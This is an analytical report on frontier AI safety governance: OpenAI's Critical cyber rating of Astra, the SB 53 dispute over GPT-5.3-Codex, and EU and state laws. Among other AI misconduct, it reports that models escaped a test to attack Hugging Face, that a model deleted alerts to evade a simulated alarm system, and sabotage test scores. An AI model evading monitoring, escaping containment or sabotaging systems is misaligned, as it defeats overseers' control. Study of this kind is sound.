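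OpenAI's new monitoring rule is unusually specific. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Up to an hour could still pass between detection and the pause, which is enough time for a fast model to do a lot.

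The large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back didn't necessarily delay the version that went on sale in September. OpenAI says it did delay parts of that version's development and release. It hasn't published its original schedule, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold delayed Astra by a few days or several months.

### Whether OpenAI halted

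OpenAI told reporters that its framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the framework calls for a halt, and none of OpenAI's announcements describes a complete stop to Astra's development.

The wording of the halt clause gives OpenAI a defence, because the clause applies to a model that has reached Critical. Until 1 September, the company said only that it couldn't rule out that its model had reached this level. It then confirmed the level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, and the clause never formally took effect.

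Anthropic's earlier policy didn't leave this gap, because the company had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. OpenAI has no such rule for development. Under its framework, OpenAI should use "extreme caution" with models "forecasted to reach" Critical and should start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and it did both.

A partial pause may also have served the clause's purpose better than a full one. A halt is meant to stop people from developing a dangerous model in unsafe conditions. Stopping work that already takes place in isolated, monitored systems adds little protection, and staff can't test a model's safeguards without running the model. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as it can while still reducing the risk. These reasons are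 sensible, but OpenAI chose which work could continue by applying controls it was still designing.

### What the threshold added to the incident

OpenAI's own accounts suggest that the threshold was not the only cause of what happened in August. On 1 September OpenAI tied the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, which would presumably have led to stronger isolation and monitoring even if Astra had been a weaker model. But OpenAI made the cause less clear by telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported.

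Some measures do follow from the threshold. The public warning of 7 August concerned only Astra's rating. On the same day, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, although its rule for other models of similar ability covered only training and testing. It also applied its strictest security to Astra, promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model, and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

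These measures were expensive. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the monitored models' computation, and OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it hasn't given a total. Experts told Fortune that the computation for investigating the July hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that expense resulted from the incident rather than the threshold.

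The threshold's most valuable effect may be the early disclosure. Without a published category, OpenAI could have continued its tests quietly and mentioned the results at launch. Because OpenAI had already publicly defined "Critical", a preliminary result was news, and reporters could compare what the company was doing with what it had written. OpenAI still deserves some credit for going public within about a day, since it could have waited until it was certain.

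### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's system card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several sets of hacking tasks. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran some of these sets independently.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, 226 challenges (Irregular) | 86 solved | 34 solved |
| The hardest seven of these | 0 solved | 0 solved |
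| Long attack scenarios, 10 challenges (Irregular) | 9 solved at least once | 6 solved at least once |
| Software modelled on parts of OpenAI's systems, 22 targets | 10 broken | 1 broken |
| Working out how finished programs behave without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Astra also scored 100% on a public test that uses known flaws. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

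OpenAI relied most on trials in which its own security experts gave Astra a goal and watched. They could step in for safety and check the results, but they couldn't offer ideas. Astra found new flaws in a widely used browser and broke through its defences after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

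These results are impressive, but they don't fully match the threshold. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and these trials covered one browser and one operating system. The experts also helped the model slightly by telling it to try again on the public version. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although both of OpenAI's conditions are about such targets. OpenAI gives no indicative score for the Critical level in its discussion of the cyber tests, so readers can't check the verdict as they can in biology.

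Someone applying the text strictly could have concluded that Astra was close to Critical but below it. OpenAI chose the higher rating, as it had in biology when the evidence was uncertain. This is evidence against the idea that it adjusted its reading of the threshold to suit the launch. But the rating was easier to accept in September than it would have been in August, because the safeguards were now in place and the label no longer delayed anything. Calling a model the first to reach Critical also advertises its capability.

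### The evidence that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm. An attacker could use it, or it could attack something without being asked. For Sol's generation, OpenAI had treated the second danger as mainly a risk of using the models inside the company. With Astra, it also began monitoring the public version for unauthorised actions.

The headline result is that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial requests for help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. The share of requests not refused was 8.5% for Astra, almost four-fifths lower than Sol's 41%.

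The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement over Sol. OpenAI used other AI models to write the requests and designed them to get past earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the requests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is a good precaution, but it is unclear how closely the other half resembled the requests Astra was trained on. The improvement is too large for these problems to explain all of it. Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate test, where the attackers could adjust their approach over several turns and were quite different from the ones in its training.

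A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough protection by itself. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. But this test used the model alone, without the classifiers and account bans that protect the public version.

Four private companies attacked the combined system. They could see more of how the safeguards responded than an ordinary user can, but found no way past them that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated search did find some that produced help with exploits. It had advantages that a real attacker lacks, including access to the model's private reasoning, and it used at least 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. OpenAI added fixes and said it was still testing them. These results suggest that serious weaknesses now take a lot of resources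 to find, though more probably exist.

Restricting access may do more than any of these measures. With the ordinary safeguards on, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration that a flaw was exploitable. For vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. The ability that made Astra Critical is therefore largely unavailable to ordinary customers unless they defeat the safeguards or get hold of a vetted account. A small group of testers had access first, and the programme followed. The restrictions also hinder honest security researchers outside the programme, since much of their work looks like an attacker's.

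The evidence about Astra acting on its own is encouraging but harder to interpret. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing a very difficult task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that seeing no failures in its tests "does not establish reliability" in other settings. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

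OpenAI also tested its older safeguards against the July incident and believes the ones on its public products would have prevented it. But the incident happened in research, where OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards.

### A standard written while the model waited

OpenAI hasn't said what results on any of these measures would have been too poor to release Astra, such as what refusal rate would have been too low or how many newly found weaknesses would have made it postpone the launch. Stein-Perlman had warned in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Astra was the first model for which that missing level mattered at the Critical threshold. Stein-Perlman was also moderately worried about the framework's thresholds, especially in cybersecurity.

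OpenAI wrote its requirements in stages. It listed new security measures on 7 August and described the isolation and monitoring rules in more detail on 18 August, ten days before it restarted the large run. Outsiders could therefore read some of the conditions for that run before OpenAI decided that it had met them. For the release, however, OpenAI set out what Critical safeguards had to achieve on 1 September, in the same post where it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough. Such safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model's most dangerous abilities and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI also said in the post that a new wave of testing was still under way.

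Words like "robustly" and "rapidly" can describe almost any serious set of safeguards, and the public record doesn't show whether OpenAI chose these requirements so that it could release Astra in early September or sincerely tried to make the model safe and stopped when it thought it had. The money spent and the delay suggest that OpenAI took the work seriously. On 1 September it was also still holding back some smaller training runs, which it is unlikely to have done for show. But expensive safeguards can still be inadequate, and nobody outside the company had the job of deciding whether these were. Outside assessors working within OpenAI could have done that.

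There is also a dispute about who was responsible inside OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to the story in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company said it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety. The newspaper hasn't withdrawn its report, but both sides agree that different people cover different dangers. This division didn't necessarily weaken the work on Astra, since the Safety Advisory Group still reviewed it. But any confusion about who was in charge would have come at a bad time, because OpenAI was about to set its first Critical standard.

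Competition may also have influenced OpenAI. In its August and September announcements, OpenAI didn't invoke the clause that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals' models in its ordinary judgment, and Fable 5 had been on general release since June. OpenAI hasn't said whether Fable 5's availability made Astra's remaining risk look smaller.

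OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the rewrite was already under way because models were reaching levels that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023. On 28 September, a month after the large run resumed, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI presented its proposals as early guidelines and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

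As of December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework. The recent announcements listed in OpenAI's *Safety* include no revision between 7 October and 9 November, although in that period the company updated its rules for how models should behave and introduced a model specialised in cybersecurity. It then described its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, the day after it released Astra's successor. A careful revision could easily take more than four months, and a rushed one might be worse. Until the revision appears, however, the only published Critical standard is the one OpenAI announced with its verdict on Astra.

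### No threshold and an unfinished one

Anthropic, which had no threshold for hacking ability, kept models of Mythos Preview's class from the general public for about two months, while OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning. The difference in timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic was more cautious, because OpenAI had strengthened its defences with each model since February and could learn from Anthropic's experience with Fable 5. Anthropic's decision still shows that a developer can act on a danger its policy doesn't mention, which is useful because every list of thresholds will leave something out.

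But Anthropic could also have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its policy. Its customers and rivals had no way to predict what it would do, and a different chief executive might choose differently next time. OpenAI had less freedom because of its halt clause. The clause did not stop development, but if OpenAI had launched Astra as usual without comment, the hacking results in the system card would have prompted obvious questions about whether it had followed the clause.

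The threshold also applied before release. Anthropic's restriction limited who could use a finished model, so it did not address the risk of a model escaping during a test. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, and Axios reported that Anthropic later found its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. A rule for Critical models that covers training and internal use addresses this risk directly. The rule could have done more if OpenAI had written the security requirements before July, but the models in the Hugging Face incident may not have been Critical, so the weaker rules for High models might still have applied.

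Neither company had settled in advance what would allow it to proceed, which probably made the danger easier to admit. Karnofsky had described the pressure inside Anthropic to find that a model was below any threshold that would force the company to stop. OpenAI declared the danger even though its threshold called for a halt, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Karnofsky, because the unfinished clause let OpenAI decide how much to stop and for how long. The declaration therefore committed it to much less than a full halt. If the revised framework sets a Critical standard that is hard to meet, OpenAI will have more reason to doubt the next result indicating that a model is Critical.

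## California's SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Until 2026, an American developer that broke or reinterpreted its safety framework risked little in practice beyond bad publicity. On 1 January, a California law called SB 53 began requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Five weeks later, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. The two sides disagreed about whether a safeguard in one column of a table depended on a condition in the next column.

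### Rules that each company writes for itself

The California Legislature's *SB 53* places its main duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must write, publish and comply with a framework. It must describe, among other things, how the company defines and tests for capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally.

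| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Review the framework and update it if appropriate | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change, with a justification | Within 30 days of making it |
| Publish a report on a new frontier model | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of the risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

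A company violates the law if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident as required, makes a materially misleading statement about how it handles catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. The state's Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025) and can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company covered.

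The law requires a company to follow its own safety rules but lets it choose them. A developer must describe how it sets its thresholds, but the legislature didn't say how high they should be. The statute does define catastrophic risk (the definition that xAI adopted, with its limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion), so a framework that ignored such events might be open to challenge. But the definition doesn't settle whether a developer should act when its model helps 1% of novices or 30%. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summed up the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

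Legislators had some reason to leave the content to the companies. Anthropic's tests for automated research stopped being useful within months, and a statute that named a test and a score would probably have been out of date before a court applied it. Stronger versions of the law had also failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law firm Steptoe says earlier proposals included compulsory third-party audits, but the final law did not.

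SB 53 gives a company 30 days after changing its framework to publish the change. A company could therefore amend its framework, release a model under the new wording the next day and publish the amendment four weeks later. It would apparently have complied as long as it said nothing misleading in the meantime. The law doesn't forbid a company from fitting a rule to a model, though it makes it harder to hide this for long.

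### How GPT-5.3-Codex came to be rated High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, describes the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI considered passing three sets of hacking tests necessary but not sufficient for the rating, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was over the High threshold, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

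In one scenario, the model had to get past a network's defences without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, and the software stopped it from finishing. It then found a key left in a log, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model tried to find another way in.

The task was to evade defences, so this isn't evidence of bad intentions. But a model that can delete the alerts in a simulated company may be able to do the same to the systems its developer uses to monitor it, which is why developers should worry about the hacking ability of models they use internally.

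To guard against misuse by customers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations about cybersecurity and set up a programme to give vetted defenders freer access. The Midas Project's complaint was about different safeguards, which protect against harmful behaviour by the model itself.

### One clause and two readings

The relevant part of the Preparedness Framework is a table of thresholds, which includes the risks of High capability in cybersecurity. According to the table, attackers could automate and scale up their operations. A model that could get around OpenAI's isolation and monitoring could also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious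 cyberattack.

OpenAI's obligations, listed in the next column, include security controls, protection against misuse, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend.

The Midas Project says this clause plainly required OpenAI to have those safeguards in place before its staff used GPT-5.3-Codex widely, because the model was High. Before the Midas Project made its accusation, OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could give that impression. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy, so in its view the clause did not require the safeguards.

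OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. Each safeguard addresses a risk, and the only risk in that row involving a misaligned model is tied to the wording about autonomy. A model that hacks very well but can stay on task for only ten minutes probably couldn't run a campaign against its own developer. A separate table in the framework, covering less mature dangers, gives this reading some support. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report on any model that is High in any main category. If that applied whatever the model's autonomy, OpenAI would have had to produce such a report for every model it had treated as High in biology since July 2025. The row seems more likely to have been meant for models with the autonomy it describes, although OpenAI labels the measure only a "potential response".

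The wording of the disputed row favours the Midas Project. A reader would normally assume that reaching the threshold triggers the listed safeguards, and that the risk column explains why they matter. Nobody treats the other safeguards in the list as conditional on the risk column. If OpenAI had wanted to make a safeguard conditional, it could have written the condition into that item, as it did with "for large-scale internal deployment".

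The appendix cited in the clause provides a stronger argument. It lists five claims OpenAI could make to show that it has dealt with misalignment, one of which is that the model cannot act autonomously. Only the High cybersecurity row of the main table refers to this appendix. If the safeguard requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use that claim to meet it, and there would be little point in listing the claim. The claim makes much more sense if the requirement applies to every model at the High cybersecurity level and OpenAI can meet it by proving that a model lacks autonomy.

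Autonomy matters on both readings, but the burden of proof differs. The Midas Project thinks OpenAI had to either show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy or protect against misalignment in some other way, whereas OpenAI thinks it had to act only if it concluded that the model had that autonomy.

### What OpenAI could show

OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". It based this conclusion on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Tests by Irregular, a security company, gave the conclusion some outside support. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the company's long attack scenarios, which required planning and recovery from mistakes.

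However, the same system card also includes evidence that the model may have had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that its results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex met OpenAI's demanding definition, which covers a whole attack, including any deception of people. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold, so it couldn't show that the model fell short either.

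OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in hacking because it couldn't rule that out. It couldn't confidently rule out long-range autonomy either, but it assumed that the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading.

The framework doesn't formally require the same caution for misuse and misalignment. Still, the outcome was convenient for OpenAI, which had spent months building most of the safeguards it needed to treat the model as High for misuse but didn't have its safeguards against misalignment ready.

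OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but it reviewed actions only after they had happened. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that this wouldn't prevent harm in the way an adequate Safeguards Report on internal use would require. It did think the monitoring gave some sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency towards misalignment.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, agreed that covert behaviour was rare. But when Apollo told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage other AI systems, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, counting the best of each ten attempts, up from 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo noted that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's defence relied mostly on inability. The tasks were short and the model was following instructions, so the result is weak evidence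 of whether it could hide sabotage in a real company.

I think OpenAI probably broke the clause as written if its staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex on a large scale, as the company's description of its monitoring suggests. OpenAI's explanation of what it had meant is believable, but it published that explanation on the day it released a model that the plainer reading would have affected. It could have fixed the wording beforehand. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither admitted that it didn't follow its plan nor updated the plan before the release. He said of the clause that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

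OpenAI's main critics, Encode and the Midas Project, are not neutral. Encode was one of the bill's sponsors, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and wants it enforced. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed both groups in connection with its legal dispute with Elon Musk. But readers don't have to trust the critics' argument about the text, because anyone can check it against the table.

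### What California has done

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, California had announced no finding about GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court had ruled on what the clause means. OpenAI maintains that it complied with the law. It also promised to clarify the wording in a future version of the Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't appear to have published that version.

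The state did act against OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), then sued in mid-November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and isolation of experimental models and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

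These are allegations, and the lawsuit doesn't settle the February dispute. The July models were experimental, and a test with reduced safeguards may not count as "large-scale internal deployment". But the incident was close to what the disputed clause was written to prevent. OpenAI's models got around its isolation and monitoring, and, by the state's account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it. If OpenAI had read the clause strictly in February, it would have had to build better internal oversight five months before the incident.

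The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes, so the complaint could still rely on SB 53. The general laws suit this case partly because they let the state ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, while SB 53 allows only a fine. SB 53 also counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident mainly when someone is hurt, and nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack.

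### Reliable promises or vague ones

SB 53 gives outsiders a good reason to take published frameworks more seriously. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised independent audits and tests of specially trained models, and it reportedly ignored both promises without legal consequences. A large developer that did the same today could face a penalty. To drop a promise, it would have to publish the change and justify it, which would give outsiders the dated record they need to judge whether it changed a rule to fit a decision.

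But the law also makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Suppose one company promises to release a model only if it answers fewer than 5% of dangerous questions, while a rival promises "appropriate safeguards". The first company then releases a model that answers 6%, and the rival releases one that answers 20%. The rival can argue that its safeguards were appropriate, but the first company has clearly violated its framework, even though its model is safer. Its lawyers would probably advise it to use vaguer wording next year.

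There isn't much evidence yet about how strong this effect is. xAI replaced its numerical cut-offs with an overall judgment in June 2026, six months after the law took effect, but it gave no reason, and much of its new text follows the European code. Meta, by contrast, added numerical thresholds when it replaced its 2025 framework. OpenAI adopted its phrase "sufficiently minimize" five months before Newsom signed the law, so SB 53 can't have caused that change. Companies already had reasons to be vague, and the fine is small enough that fear of embarrassment or of other lawsuits may matter more.

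The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also suggests that SB 53 could discourage candour. Critics could make their case largely because OpenAI had written that its monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report, a sentence it could easily have left out. The law forbids materially misleading statements, but a company can say much less than OpenAI did without misleading anyone.

SB 53 exempts a statement from its ban on misleading claims if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Because the clause in OpenAI's framework is ambiguous, this exemption would probably cover the company's statement that it was confident in its compliance. The exemption doesn't extend to the duty to comply with the framework, so a court would have to decide what the clause required before ruling on that charge.

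Contract law addresses this problem by letting courts interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. If courts did the same with safety frameworks, companies would have a strong reason to write clearly. SB 53 contains no such rule, and courts are often reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear requirement. The legislature could add a rule like the one in contract law, as SB 53 requires the state to reconsider the law every year. The Next Web reported that OpenAI asked California in August to toughen the law.

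### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, less than four months after the dispute, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes it as both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European code. Much of its wording comes from the Preparedness Framework. For example, the description of its top tier for cyberattacks is almost identical to that of the Critical level, but the rules about what OpenAI must do when a model reaches that tier are quite different.

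| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when a model reaches the top level for hacking? | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security | No halt; OpenAI won't deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |
| Does High hacking ability require safeguards against misalignment in internal use? | Yes, in the disputed clause | No such rule; it covers internal use "in some cases" |
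| Which safeguards go with which level? | A list for each level | "Appropriate" safeguards, tailored to the model |
| Can OpenAI relax its safeguards because of a rival? | Yes, on three conditions | No clause on rivals |
| How does OpenAI make changes? | Leadership decides after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes, board committees see material ones, and reasons appear within 30 days |

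Under the newer document, the February dispute would hardly have been possible, because even an outsider with every result in the system card would have struggled to identify a rule that OpenAI had broken. GPT-5.3-Codex would have been in the middle tier for cyberattacks, which carries no specific safeguards. The document also has tiers for the danger of a model evading control, but they carry no specific safeguards either, and OpenAI calls them "exploratory" except where they concern AI self-improvement.

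In August, when OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, its promise to halt the model's development was only in the Preparedness Framework. If SB 53 binds OpenAI to the Frontier Governance Framework alone, breaking that promise wouldn't by itself have breached the law's duty to comply. OpenAI says it designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses the Preparedness Framework to set out its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

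OpenAI may have written a separate document because it is easier to manage, rather than to escape liability, since California and the EU define covered models and serious harm differently from the Preparedness Framework. A court might also decide that the law covers both documents, because OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation and writes in the newer document that the two together describe its practices. Even if the court didn't, a materially misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk could break the law wherever it appeared.

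The newer document is also stricter in some respects. It counts much smaller disasters as severe, makes no exception for when rivals act recklessly, and commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but it gives this as an example of past practice, not as a rule. Several of these improvements closely match legal requirements. The law seems to have made OpenAI's procedures more definite but left its release rules less definite.

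The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on its tracking of several companies to argue more broadly that developers are grading their own work and also "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against". SB 53 lets a state official check a company's assessment of its own compliance, but companies still write the standards.

### What Europe, New York and Illinois add

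The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets more detailed requirements for the content of a framework than SB 53 does. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the standard way for a developer to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must define the level of risk it would accept, using measurable tiers of capability and a margin for error, and justify its choice. It must then give its framework and a report on each covered model to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The company may not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable by its own criteria. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

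The code also requires every signatory to assess four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. That probably explains why OpenAI lists manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework after dropping persuasion from its main framework. The code also calls for tiers for manipulation. The public version of the Frontier Governance Framework has none, though the full version that goes to the regulator may.

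Companies still propose their own thresholds, but they have to defend them to the AI Office, which can ask for evidence and impose fines. If OpenAI had put the disputed clause to a regulator in advance, the regulator could have asked what would happen if a model was High in hacking and nobody knew whether it was autonomous. How much the code constrains developers depends on whether the AI Office asks such questions and rejects weak answers. Much of that exchange is confidential, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it does.

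New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is much closer to California's law. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have given courts a standard independent of any company's framework, but the state dropped it from the final version.

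Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

| Law | What it asks of thresholds | Who can challenge the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Describe how the company sets and tests them | The Attorney General, mainly if the company breaks its own framework |
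| EU Code of Practice | Cover four named dangers, make the tiers measurable and justify them | The AI Office, including on whether the criteria are good enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish them in a framework | The state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish them in a framework | The state, and independent auditors from 2028 |

Of the four, only the European code has much direct influence on what the thresholds contain, but it doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before a developer withholds it. The American laws mostly govern whether a developer publishes its rules, follows them and reports accidents.

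Audits could still affect the content of a framework indirectly. An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance in February 2026 would have had to choose a reading of the disputed clause or ask the company to rewrite it. Annual audits would also make it harder for a company to claim for the first time, on the day of a release, that a clause is ambiguous. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework can't object that the framework is too weak, so a developer that had promised only "appropriate" safeguards would probably pass.

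## Outside assessors and criteria fixed in advance

If auditors check a company only against its own framework, the company can still choose the criteria, even after it has seen the results. A developer could instead commit to its criteria before seeing the results, as medical researchers have done for more than two decades. Their experience gives some idea of how much difference this makes.

### Heart trials before and after registration

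A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and artery width. If researchers can choose the main outcome afterwards, they have the same freedom as the psychologists who falsely concluded that a Beatles song makes students younger. To register a trial, researchers enter its design in a public database and declare a primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment.

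*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded each trial at more than $500,000 a year.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
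| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The most persuasive evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials alone. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make one of those measures the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the earlier rate.

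The before-and-after comparison is weaker, and Kaplan and Irvin say it can't show that registration caused the fall. Researchers registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones before publication, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Twelve of the later trials first received funding before Congress created the registry in 1997, so their researchers probably registered them partway through. Disappointing results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120.

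### What a developer would register

To register a capability test, a developer would have to write down details that companies now often decide late or in private. An entry for a hypothetical biology test might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Meaningful help to novices in making a known pathogen |
| Model | The strongest version, at the highest settings, trained not to refuse |
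| Test | A laboratory trial with 30 novices using the model and 30 using 2021 tools |
| Measure | The rise in the success rate, in percentage points |
| Cut-off | The model is below the threshold only if the trial rules out a rise of 10 points or more, with 95% confidence |
| Unclear result | The developer treats the model as over the threshold |
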